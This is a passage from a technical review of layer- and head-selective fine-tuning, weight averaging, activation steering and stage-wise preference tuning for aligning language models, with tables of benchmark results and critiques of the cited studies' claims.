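Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by score, divided them into four equal groups, and trained one group with all other heads frozen. They recommend training the quarter with the lowest scores, which they call the safe zone. For comparison, they also trained the quarter with the highest scores, a random quarter, and all heads together. They applied rank-32 LoRA to the query matrices only and made one pass over 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. The model learned by imitating written responses, without preference pairs.

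In the table, the general average covers MMLU, CSQA (a commonsense test) and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The safety average is the share of harmful prompts that the model resisted in three test sets. The last column divides the loss in the general average by the gain in the safety average, which Cai and colleagues call the utility cost ratio. The values here are calculated from the two averages.

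| Model and trained heads | MMLU | CSQA | GSM8K | MATH | General average | Safety average | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 59.38 | 73.23 | 87.40 | 44.40 | 66.10 | 67.22 | – |
| All heads | 46.28 | 60.84 | 20.80 | 19.20 | 36.78 | 90.61 | 1.25 |
| Random quarter | 52.56 | 63.23 | 75.73 | 39.73 | 57.81 | 94.43 | 0.30 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 48.52 | 63.83 | 68.80 | 42.93 | 56.02 | 91.79 | 0.41 |
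| Lowest-conflict quarter | 55.73 | 69.42 | 77.20 | 43.00 | 61.34 | 92.62 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 68.63 | 80.50 | 91.00 | 67.40 | 76.89 | 57.33 | – |
| All heads | 67.81 | 80.83 | 24.20 | 26.80 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 0.86 |
| Random quarter | 67.35 | 81.38 | 71.40 | 61.73 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 0.30 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 65.68 | 77.23 | 36.20 | 40.20 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 1.10 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 68.28 | 81.08 | 83.80 | 60.00 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 0.15 |
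| Mistral-7B, untuned | 46.98 | 59.13 | 27.80 | 8.00 | 35.47 | 50.11 | – |
| All heads | 38.49 | 49.78 | 11.60 | 4.40 | 26.07 | 73.03 | 0.41 |
| Random quarter | 43.37 | 52.39 | 19.40 | 8.33 | 30.86 | 66.07 | 0.29 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 27.78 | 25.72 | 19.00 | 4.60 | 19.27 | 70.22 | 0.81 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 47.62 | 56.35 | 18.80 | 7.40 | 32.54 | 65.14 | 0.19 |

The case for restricted tuning requires a measure of harm per unit of learning, and the cost ratio is close to that. It was lowest for the low-conflict heads in all three models, at roughly half to two thirds of the ratio for random heads. This is good evidence that tuning some parts of a model does less harm than tuning others for the same gain in safety.

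However, most of the recovered ability came from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them raised the general average by 21.0 points, and choosing the quarter by conflict score added another 3.5. The corresponding gains were 20.6 and 2.8 points on Qwen, and 4.8 and 1.7 on Mistral. The score was better at identifying heads to avoid. Training the highest-conflict quarter instead of a random one lowered the average by 15.6 points on Qwen and 11.6 on Mistral, but by only 1.8 on Llama.

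Cai and colleagues state in the abstract that skipping high-conflict heads reduces the loss of ability "without compromising safety". That is true of Llama, but on Qwen and Mistral, training only the low-conflict quarter of heads left the model seven to eight points less safe than training all of them. Training the low-conflict quarter was better than training a random quarter on both averages only for Qwen.

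Whole-model tuning barely changed Qwen's MMLU score but cut its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 91.0% to 24.2%. The model was prompted to work step by step and give its final answer in a fixed format, but in the examples that Cai and colleagues print, the tuned model writes only an answer, which is sometimes correct. Some of the loss may therefore be a change in style, as with the formatting errors that Yuan found, though skipping the steps would also cause real mistakes.

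A second set of runs added PCGrad, an older method that resolves gradient conflicts much as the remedy of Sun and colleagues does.

| Trained heads, with PCGrad | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety | Mistral, general | Mistral, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 59.71 | 89.76 | 74.14 | 77.04 | 38.59 | 58.94 |
| Random quarter | 60.21 | 89.82 | 57.72 | 74.63 | 35.76 | 65.86 |
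| Highest-conflict quarter | 61.99 | 91.40 | 55.66 | 77.29 | 34.91 | 68.55 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 64.80 | 89.65 | 74.17 | 80.38 | 36.52 | 65.37 |

With PCGrad, a developer can train every head and still avoid most of the loss. On Qwen, this gave a general average of 74.14, slightly higher than training only the low-conflict heads without PCGrad, but safety was 4.5 points lower. Training only the low-conflict heads with PCGrad worked best on Llama and Qwen. On Mistral, training all heads with PCGrad gave the highest general average but the lowest safety.

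Two of these results don't fit the explanation. The highest-conflict quarter of Llama beat the random quarter on both averages. On Qwen, adding PCGrad to a random quarter lowered the general average by almost 13 points, though the method is meant to protect general ability. Chance variation between training runs could be large enough to produce both results.

Cai and colleagues report that every score is an average over three seeds, but many of the mathematics scores for models tuned without PCGrad probably come from a single run. Both mathematics tests used 500 problems, so the accuracy of a single run is always a multiple of 0.2 points. Only about a third of three-run averages would be multiples of 0.2, but 19 of the 24 mathematics scores for these models are.

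The correlation between conflict score and damage is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cai and colleagues calculated it over the four groups of heads in each model and got values from 0.73 to 0.95. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Measuring one head takes about a minute with 100 examples on an Nvidia H800, or 17 hours for Llama's 1,024 heads on a single processor. The developer needs to do this only once per model, unless the set of desired abilities changes. Cai and colleagues found that the pattern of conflict depended on the task, so a map made with MMLU may not protect programming or creative writing. They also made the map before training, never updated it, and left out the MLPs, which hold most of a model's weights.

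### Middle segments in supervised fine-tuning

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, chose layers by comparing models before and after supervised fine-tuning, with no preference tuning. The models were Mistral-7B and OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The representations stayed similar in most layers and diverged in the last ones. In a separate fine-tuning run on OLMo2-13B, the weights also changed most near the output, about twice as much as in the early layers.

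Zhao and colleagues concluded that the middle layers are better to train than the last ones, because large changes near the output overwrite the model's existing knowledge, while the middle layers can absorb new information with less disruption. Their method, Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, places LoRA matrices between roughly 20% and 80% of the way up the stack.

Their direct evidence for this reading is slight. When they replaced layers of the original OLMo2-13B with the fine-tuned versions, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points for the first fifth of the layers, fell by 0.2 for the last fifth, and rose by 0.3 for layers in the middle.

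The choice of which segments to train made a larger difference. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo2 model into five equal segments and trained LoRA adapters in various combinations of segments, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with segments numbered from input to output.

| Model | All layers | Best middle combination | Edge segment |
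|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19% | – | 13.5% (segment 5) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% (segment 2) | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% (segments 2–4) | 22% (segment 1) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% (segments 2 and 3) | 25% (segment 1) |

Zhao and colleagues report a largest gain of 10.2% in the abstract, but the two scores for OLMo2-7B differ by 9.5 points. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models each gained three points. A different combination scored best in each model, and the best score from several noisy trials tends to fall when the trial is repeated. The middle layers did better than the edge layers, but the comparisons include no randomly chosen layers, so a scattered selection might have done at least as well.

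The description of the best-performing segment is also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues call segment 2 of OLMo2-7B "upper-middle", but they describe segment 5 as the one next to the output, which would put segment 2 in the lower half. If that numbering is right, the largest gain came from layers 20% to 40% of the way up.

To test retention, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On two sets of instruction prompts, training only segments 3 and 4 of OLMo2-13B gave perplexities of 14.54 and 13.60, compared with 14.70 and 13.76 for training all layers. The difference is about 1%, which they call effective mitigation of forgetting. Predicting instruction prompts is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, and segments 3 and 4 were not the combination that did best on GSM8K.

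### Bottom, middle or top

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with a preference for the middle layers. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions, then ran DPO on one or three layers at either end of the stack. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both measure win rates against a reference model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures here correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

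| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.60 | 6.71 |
| Top layer | 4.03 | 8.20 | 5.67 |
| Top three | 4.05 | 10.40 | 6.32 |
| Bottom layer | 14.94 | 24.80 | 7.37 |
| Bottom three | 16.38 | 25.30 | 7.40 |
| All 32 | 20.16 | 26.20 | 7.47 |

Tuning only the bottom layer produced 69% of the gain from whole-model tuning on AlpacaEval 2 and 94% on Arena-Hard. Tuning only the top layer produced little gain and lowered the MT-Bench score by a full point. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with 9.49% on AlpacaEval 2 for the bottom layer and 3.52% for the top, possibly because the frozen layers above can build on a change in the bottom layer, while the top layer can only adjust a nearly complete representation.

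Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that the bottom beats the top on two Llama models, but they did not train a middle layer or a random one, so the middle could be better than either. The losses in the 2026 window search fit this, with Llama's middle layers doing best, followed by the bottom and then the top. Supervised training gave similar results in *DiaBlo* (2025), a method that trains only certain sub-blocks of each weight matrix. When it trained eight layers of Llama3-8B at a time, accuracy on GSM8K was 60.67% for layers 0–7, 58.92% for layers 8–15, 40.47% for layers 16–23 and 31.63% for layers 24–31.

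The evidence against the last layers is fairly consistent for Llama, but it is still unclear how low to start. Results differ in other model families. In the window search on Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest window was the worst, and in OLMo2-13B the first fifth of the layers did clearly worse than the middle. Part of the disagreement over depth may therefore come from differences between models.

Training settings may explain another part. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both the bottom and top layers, ten times the rate they chose for whole-model tuning at 8 billion parameters. The drop in MT-Bench suggests that this was too high for the top layer, which might have done better with its own rate. They also set DPO's β to 0.01, while Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in the 2026 revision. When Zhu and colleagues trained one new layer inserted below the first, raising β from 0.01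 to 0.1 cut the AlpacaEval 2 result from 17.66% to 7.08%, a drop nearly as large as the gap between the bottom and top layers.

The studies also trained different weights. Zhu and colleagues updated all the weights of a layer, including its MLP, while the window search added LoRA only to attention. Shi and colleagues found that this choice affects the result. On Llama 2-7B, MT-Bench scores were 3.82 with LoRA in attention alone, 3.92 with LoRA in the MLPs alone, and 3.98 with LoRA in all matrices. If the bottom layer's advantage depends on its MLP, a search confined to attention would miss it.

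The studies also started with different kinds of models. The Llama model that Zhu and colleagues tuned won only 3.06% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before DPO, so a general change in how it answers could improve it a lot. Tuning a single early layer may be enough to make that change, but not to teach something more specific to a model that already answers well. DiaBlo also started with models that had no instruction training, but its goal was mathematics.

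Finally, the studies measured success differently. Zhu and colleagues used judges' ratings and found the early layers best, while the window search used loss and found the middle layers best. The two measures also gave conflicting results within a single Llama model when Chen and colleagues removed trained adapters. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to train each layer of one model from the same starting point, with a learning rate chosen for each layer, and record both the loss and the judges' ratings.

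None of this shows that a favourable depth also limits interference. In the experiments with an inserted layer, DPO raised Llama's GSM8K score from 57.01% to 60.65% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.22% to 72.71%. Qwen paid a considerable alignment tax even though DPO trained only a single layer at the very bottom and every original weight was frozen.

### How much a model needs a layer and how easily it changes

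A layer can be important because the model depends on it or because training changes it a lot. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They defined a layer's necessity as the rise in loss when the model skips it, and its plasticity as the size of the LoRA update it receives during fine-tuning.

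In every transformer that Abbes and colleagues tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings were negatively correlated. The models depended most on early layers and changed most in late ones. The first layer accounted for about 62% of the total necessity in the transformers, but the correlation remained negative, though weaker, when they left that layer out. It also remained negative when they trained all the weights instead of LoRA matrices. In the two largest transformers, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was close to zero.

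State-space models, which carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, behaved differently. In most of those Abbes and colleagues tested, the most important layers overlapped with the ones that changed most.

A large update is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025), weights changed most in the upper layers across many fine-tuned models, but changes about 60% of the way up the stack correlated most strongly with better performance. Testing a model with a layer skipped isn't a sure guide either. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), which proposes another method of training only selected layers, cites experiments in which deleting or swapping layers did serious damage at both ends of the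 stack and little in the middle. Those experiments show which layers the original model can do without, but not how training a layer affects the model's other abilities.

Abbes and colleagues tested this last point with two tasks. They measured plasticity on task A and selected the six most plastic layers, the six least plastic or a random six. They trained those layers on task A, then on task B, and measured how much the model's perplexity on task A had risen. Over 66 pairs of runs on transformers, training the most plastic layers caused significantly more forgetting than training the least plastic ones. Over 54 pairs on state-space models, the results did not establish a difference. The random six were a baseline in both model families, but the reported significance tests compare only the most and least plastic layers.

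They also compared these selections with elastic weight consolidation, a method that trains all layers but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task. In two small transformers, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B, this method prevented less forgetting than training only the least plastic layers. In Mamba-790M, a state-space model, it prevented more forgetting than any selection of layers. Perplexity on task A rose to 1.45 times its earlier value with elastic weight consolidation, compared with 1.68 times when training only the least plastic layers and 2.21 times when training only the most plastic.

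For transformers, Abbes and colleagues advise developers to keep adapters away from the early layers that the model depends on most, or to protect those layers when the model is trained on several tasks in sequence. Their test gives little support for this advice, because the least plastic layers, which are mostly early ones, showed the least forgetting.

The forgetting ratio also leaves out how much the model learned, which limits its use to developers. A layer that barely changes has little opportunity to overwrite task A, but it may not learn task B well either. To account for this, Cai and colleagues divided the damage by the gain. A similar ratio for the two tasks would show whether training the least plastic layers causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning, or whether those layers just change less.

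## Protecting, merging and steering individual layers

Besides training selected layers, a developer can treat a model's layers differently by freezing the parts that an existing behaviour depends on and training the rest, mixing some of the original weights back in after training, or adding to the model's representations while it runs. A model that has learned less has usually also lost less, so comparing the side effects of these methods is informative only if the models gained about the same amount in the target behaviour.

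### Freezing the parts that refusal depends on

Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, tried to prevent this by freezing a small share of the model's units, meaning single neurons and channels inside the layers. They scored the importance of unit j as

Iⱼ = (variance of the unit's activation) · ‖Wⱼ‖²

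where Wⱼ holds the weights that carry the activation onward. A unit with nearly the same activation on every prompt scores low, because it contributes little more than a constant. Li and Kim computed the scores once on general tasks and once on safety prompts. They then sorted the units into those that matter mainly for safety, mainly for general ability, for both, or for neither.

They checked the groups by removing units. In Llama 2-7B-Chat with no system prompt, removing the safety group, 1.3% of all units, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 84%. The average over six general tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. Refusal depends on those units, but that doesn't show that keeping them fixed will preserve refusal while the rest of the model changes.

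To test this, Li and Kim froze the safety group and the most important of the shared units, together about 7.5% of the model, and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca or Dolly, two sets of ordinary instructions. In a stricter version, they froze both groups entirely, about 72% of the units in Llama 2. On Llama 3, they limited both versions to the first 12 layers because they lacked computing power. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

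| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Smaller set frozen | Both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2-7B, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3-8B, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3-8B, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing the smaller set prevented about half of the increase on Llama 2. On Llama 3, it prevented only 18% of the increase with Alpaca and 26% with Dolly, possibly in part because the freezing covered only 12 layers there. The abstract's claim that the method lets a model "retain its safety attributes" is too strong, particularly for Llama 3. The results for the smaller set may also make the method look more effective than it is, since Li and Kim mention an initial epoch of training with both groups frozen.

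They tried to equalize learning by doubling the number of epochs for the models with frozen units, which then reached a training loss equal to or lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement in safety therefore probably doesn't come from learning less, although equal training loss doesn't guarantee equally good answers to new instructions.

Li and Kim compared their method with LoRA, which freezes every original weight, but not with a model that had a random 7.5% of its units frozen. After LoRA training on Dolly, 27.2% of Llama 2's responses were highly harmful, more than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing weights evidently doesn't protect a behaviour if newly added matrices can change the representation.

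*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026) reports a harder test of the same idea. Researchers froze all the layers up to the depth where they had located refusal, then trained six models on harmful examples. With a hundred examples, refusal stayed near zero in all six models. With fewer examples, freezing helped in four of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0–17 moved the damage from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Hase and colleagues' explanation for fact editing would fit this result, since a change at one depth can override what layers at another depth contribute. Harmful examples are a much stronger attack than Alpaca or Dolly, so the result limits Li and Kim's claim without contradicting their figures.

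Similarly, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which freezing safety-related weights was not enough to preserve safety. Disagreement about where those weights are doesn't seem to be the main problem, since *Surgery* (2026) reviews several ways of finding safety-critical layers and concludes that most of them identify the early and middle layers, such as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

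### Training the parts a model barely uses

Li and Kim also tried using units that matter for neither safety nor general ability as spare capacity for new behaviour. They fine-tuned the original Llama-7B on Alpaca, updating either all its weights or only the 20% of units they had ranked as redundant.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
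| None | 9.24 | 32.20 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| All weights | 8.8 | 37.8 | 2.83 | 1.47 |
| Redundant units only | 13.4 | 33.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

They again doubled the epochs to match the training loss, and describe the result as alignment without an alignment tax. But whole-model tuning had very little alignment tax to begin with. It raised scores on the seven other knowledge and reasoning tests and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.44 points, or about six of the test's 1,319 problems. The restricted model did better on mathematics and in conversation but gained only 1.5 points on MMLU, compared with 5.6 for whole-model tuning.

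The experiment is stronger evidence for efficient training than for preventing interference. The models were trained to follow general instructions using written answers, with no refusals or preference pairs. Li and Kim expected the result to hold for safety training too, but acknowledged that they had not tried DPO or PPO.

### Averaging the original and aligned models

A developer can also train the whole model and undo part of the change afterwards. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of a model before and after alignment. If θₖ⁰ is a weight in block k before alignment and θₖ is the same weight afterwards, the merged model uses

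θₖ′ = αₖ · θₖ + (1 − αₖ) · θₖ⁰

With αₖ = 0 the block returns to its original state, and with αₖ = 1 it stays fully aligned. Uniform averaging uses one ratio for the whole model. Lin and colleagues' method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), gives each block its own ratio but fixes the mean of the ratios at a chosen value. The example below follows one weight in each of three blocks, with a mean ratio of 0.2 for both methods. Uniform averaging uses 0.2 for every block, and HMA uses 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

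| Block | Original weight | Aligned weight | Uniform average | HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Middle third | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Last third | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 layers. Lin and colleagues aligned it by repeatedly generating 32 responses to a prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell. They compared uniform averaging with stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. For each method, they varied the strength and plotted reward against retained ability. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Ouyang and colleagues had used a different remedy, mixing in pretraining text. Averaging beat it on common sense and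 translation but not on reading comprehension.

The effect depended on which block of layers was averaged. Averaging only the first third improved both the reward and the other abilities, and this also held for models trained with DPO and PPO. Lin and colleagues suggest that different tasks share simple language features in the lower layers, so combining two versions of those features helps both tasks. Their mathematical argument covers a classifier with one layer of features, which is much simpler than a 26-layer transformer.

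HMA finds its ratios without data on the abilities it is meant to protect. Lin and colleagues collected about 2,000 high-reward responses from the aligned model and chose the ratios that made those responses most likely, keeping the mean ratio fixed to limit forgetting. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios left more room to optimise for reward.

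Against uniform averaging, HMA had a better trade-off for every alignment algorithm they tried. These results are curves rather than single scores, so a reader can compare how much ability each method retains at the same reward. Few studies of layer-by-layer methods offer such a comparison. HMA also beat uniform averaging on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, with a separate preference model judging the responses. A further test, which used GPT-4 as the judge for AlpacaEval 2, compares HMA only with the aligned models before averaging:

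| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved, but uniform averaging might have improved them too. Zephyr-7B-β gained 1.22 points on AlpacaEval 2, equivalent to about ten of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which is close to the uncertainty in each score.

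The ratios are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues recommend a mean ratio of 0.2 and report no loss of alignment at that value. By their formula, that keeps only about a fifth of the change that alignment made, so one would expect the reward to drop. They may have reversed the ratio in the experiments. It is also unclear whether the chosen value is a mean, because an appendix scales the block ratios to add up to it. Developers using the method should therefore test a range of ratios.

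More recent methods change selected parts of a fine-tuned model to restore its safety. *Surgery* describes NLSR, which replaces the weights of damaged safety neurons with those from a reference model, without further training. In the formula above, this means a ratio of 0 for those neurons and 1 for everything else. *SLDR* (2026) adds a recovery adapter to a few layers and applies it only under certain conditions. It chooses the layers by measuring whether strengthening each one makes the model refuse more or less. This identifies layers that affect refusal, but doesn't measure how much the repair reduces helpfulness.

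Repair may be feasible because fine-tuning doesn't erase everything that refusal depends on. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a probe could still recognize harmful requests with 98% accuracy after a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned, but a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, stopped working. In layers 15–19, the representations had changed more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, so a repair might need to change only part of the model.

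### Adding behaviour vectors at separate layers

Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the representation while the model runs:

h′ = h + c · v

Here h is the representation at one layer, v is a vector associated with a behaviour, and c sets its strength. A negative c pushes the model away from the behaviour. Researchers compute v by running the model on questions paired with answers that show the behaviour, then on the same questions with the opposite answers, and averaging the differences between the representations.

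Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tested whether several behaviours interfere less when each is steered at its own layer. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, they computed steering vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 500 questions for each. They first combined all five into one vector at layer 15, trying sums and averages with different weights. Most combinations had weak or unexpected effects, and only myopia, the preference for smaller immediate rewards, still responded substantially in the intended direction.

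They then added each vector at its own layer. The results were better, but uneven:

| Behaviour | Layer | Effect compared with steering it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | 11 | Similar |
| Wealth seeking | 12 | Similar |
| Political sycophancy | 13 | None, as when steered alone |
| Agreeableness | 14 | Smaller, and reversed at low strengths |
| Anti-immigration views | 15 | Smaller, and only at low strengths |

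van der Weij and colleagues argue that separate injection disturbs each behaviour's own pattern less. However, separate layers don't keep the vectors apart. Each layer adds to a shared representation, so much of the vector from layer 11 is still present when the fifth vector joins it at layer 15. From there to the output, the model processes something close to the sum of all five. Separate injection may have worked better because each vector came from the layer that received it, or because the researchers tried 80 nonzero strengths, whereas they tested the combined vectors only at a few preset ones. They also didn't assign the same behaviours to the five layers in a different order, so the results don't show that any behaviour belongs at its particular depth.

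The study doesn't compare side effects at equal gain either. Separate injection at a strength of 1, in either direction, lowered next-word prediction accuracy on ordinary text and code by about two percentage points. The study did not run this test for the combined vectors, although some of them made the model give nearly the same answer to every question. The behaviour tests used only yes/no and A/B questions, so they don't show how steering five behaviours at once affects longer answers.

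Another experiment in the study does compare gain and damage layer by layer. The researchers tried to reduce the model's ability to predict code while preserving its ability to predict other text. At layer 15, a 40% relative loss of accuracy on code came with a 20% loss on text. With weaker steering, a 10% loss on code came with only about a 3% loss on text. Other layers had different trade-offs, and at layer 0 the same procedure improved code prediction. Achieving the same effect on the target skill can therefore do more damage to other skills at one layer than at another, at least when the intervention adds a vector instead of changing weights.

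### An added layer with adjustable influence

The added bottom layer mentioned among the bottom-versus-top results combines training with control while the model runs. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, copy a model's first layer, set the copy's output weights to zero so that it initially changes nothing, and place it below the original layers. DPO then trains only the copy. When the finished model runs, it processes the text once with the added layer and once without it, then mixes the two sets of logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token:

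logits = λ · (with the added layer) + (1 − λ) · (without it)

At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before DPO, and at λ = 1 it uses the added layer fully. Higher values exaggerate the change. If two possible tokens have logits of 2 and 1 without the layer and 1 and 2 with it, the second token's probability is 27% at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 0.5, 73% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 2. Mixing the two paths earlier, between layers, often made the model repeat exclamation marks.

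The table compares the added layer with DPO on all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Each MT-Bench test has a question and a follow-up that depends on it, with a separate score for each turn. The last row shows DeRa, an older method that applies the same mixing formula to the original model and the fully tuned one.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | First turn | Second turn | GSM8K (%) |
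|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO (λ = 0) | 5.42 | 8.30 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.22 |
| Full DPO | 25.20 | 45.50 | 8.21 | 7.80 | – |
| Added layer, λ = 0.5 | 14.19 | 30.50 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.75 |
| Added layer, λ = 1 | 25.74 | 45.10 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.71 |
| Added layer, λ = 1.5 | 30.69 | 50.80 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 68.99 |
| Added layer, λ = 2 | 30.99 | 50.30 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.50 |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 36.53 | 58.00 | 8.59 | 8.28 | – |

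At λ = 1, the added layer and full DPO improved the first three measures by almost the same amount, but the added layer had worse side effects. It lowered the second-turn score from 7.01 to 6.70, while full DPO raised it to 7.80. In one example, the model with the added layer solved a puzzle about parked cars but answered the follow-up about the cars' colours with a list of generally popular colours. On the other three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the added layer at λ = 1 raised the second-turn score and finished only 0.09 to 0.15 points below full DPO.

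They attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. When they gave a model a second epoch of training on longer conversations before DPO, its second-turn score rose from 7.20 to 7.39 at λ = 1 and fell below its starting value only at λ = 2. According to its caption, that test used Qwen2-7B, an older model, so it may not explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

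Confining the change to one added layer, or the settings used to train that layer, probably contributed to the second-turn drop. The data can't fully explain it, because full DPO used the same dataset and improved the second turn. Exaggerating the change isn't enough to cause the drop either, since DeRa reached 8.28 at λ = 2.

The gains may not have been as equal as the overall scores suggest. In the main comparison, the added layer used a DPO β of 0.005 and full DPO used 0.01. When both used 0.005, full DPO scored slightly higher, with 26.94% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.70% on Arena-Hard. The judge, a larger model from the Qwen2.5 family, may also share some of the smaller model's preferences.

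As λ increased, each point gained on Arena-Hard came with a larger loss on GSM8K. Moving λ from 0 to 0.5 raised Arena-Hard by 22.2 points and lowered GSM8K by 4.5, a loss of 0.2 points for each point gained. That loss rose to 0.35 and then 0.65 points over the next two steps, and the step from 1.5 to 2 lowered both scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the added layer improved GSM8K at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 the score fell to 54.74%, below its starting value. Zhu and colleagues give no GSM8K results for full DPO, so these results don't show whether tuning the whole model would have lowered the score more or less.

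A developer can use a lower λ where the side effects matter most. In a separate test, setting λ to 1 for the first turn and 0 for the second gave a second-turn score of 7.61. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 35 minutes for full DPO. But the model has to process every text along two paths, which doubles the memory for stored attention results and slows its output.

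## Teaching behaviours in successive stages

In stage-wise alignment, a developer might tune a model for helpfulness first and for safety afterwards. The second stage often undoes part of the first, although in theory two ideal stages of preference tuning produce the same model as one stage that combines both goals. Most stage-wise methods are designed to prevent this loss.

### Two ideal stages equal one

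As in the derivation of DPO, the best model for a reward r under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β):

π₁(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal apart from rescaling". Suppose r measures helpfulness. A second stage then takes π₁ as its frozen reference and applies a safety reward g with weight λ. Its solution is

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(λg(x,y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) + λg(x,y))/β)

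The last expression is the solution for training in one stage on the weighted sum r + λg. The order of multiplication doesn't change the product, so safety could be trained first. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, proved this for a developer who wants the most helpful model whose average safety stays above a chosen threshold. The right λ depends on that threshold.

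Suppose someone asks how to use a strong drain cleaner, and the model has three possible responses. The multipliers are exp(r/β) and exp(λg/β).

| Response | Original | Helpfulness multiplier | Safety multiplier | Helpfulness only | Safety only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without warnings | 50% | 4 | 1 | 64.5% | 10.2% | 17.9% |
| Instructions with warnings | 30% | 3 | 8 | 29.0% | 49.0% | 64.3% |
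| Refusal | 20% | 1 | 10 | 6.5% | 40.8% | 17.9% |

The helpfulness stage changes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 2, 0.9 and 0.2. The safety stage then changes these to 2, 7.2 and 2, and dividing each by their sum, 11.2, gives the last column. Applying the safety stage first gives 0.5, 2.4 and 2, and applying the helpfulness multipliers to these gives the same 2, 7.2 and 2.

The second stage must use the first stage's model as its reference. If it used the original model instead, its ideal result would match the "safety only" column, and the helpfulness training would have no effect. The proof also requires measuring drift with the form of KL divergence that RLHF and DPO use.

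### Why real training departs from the ideal

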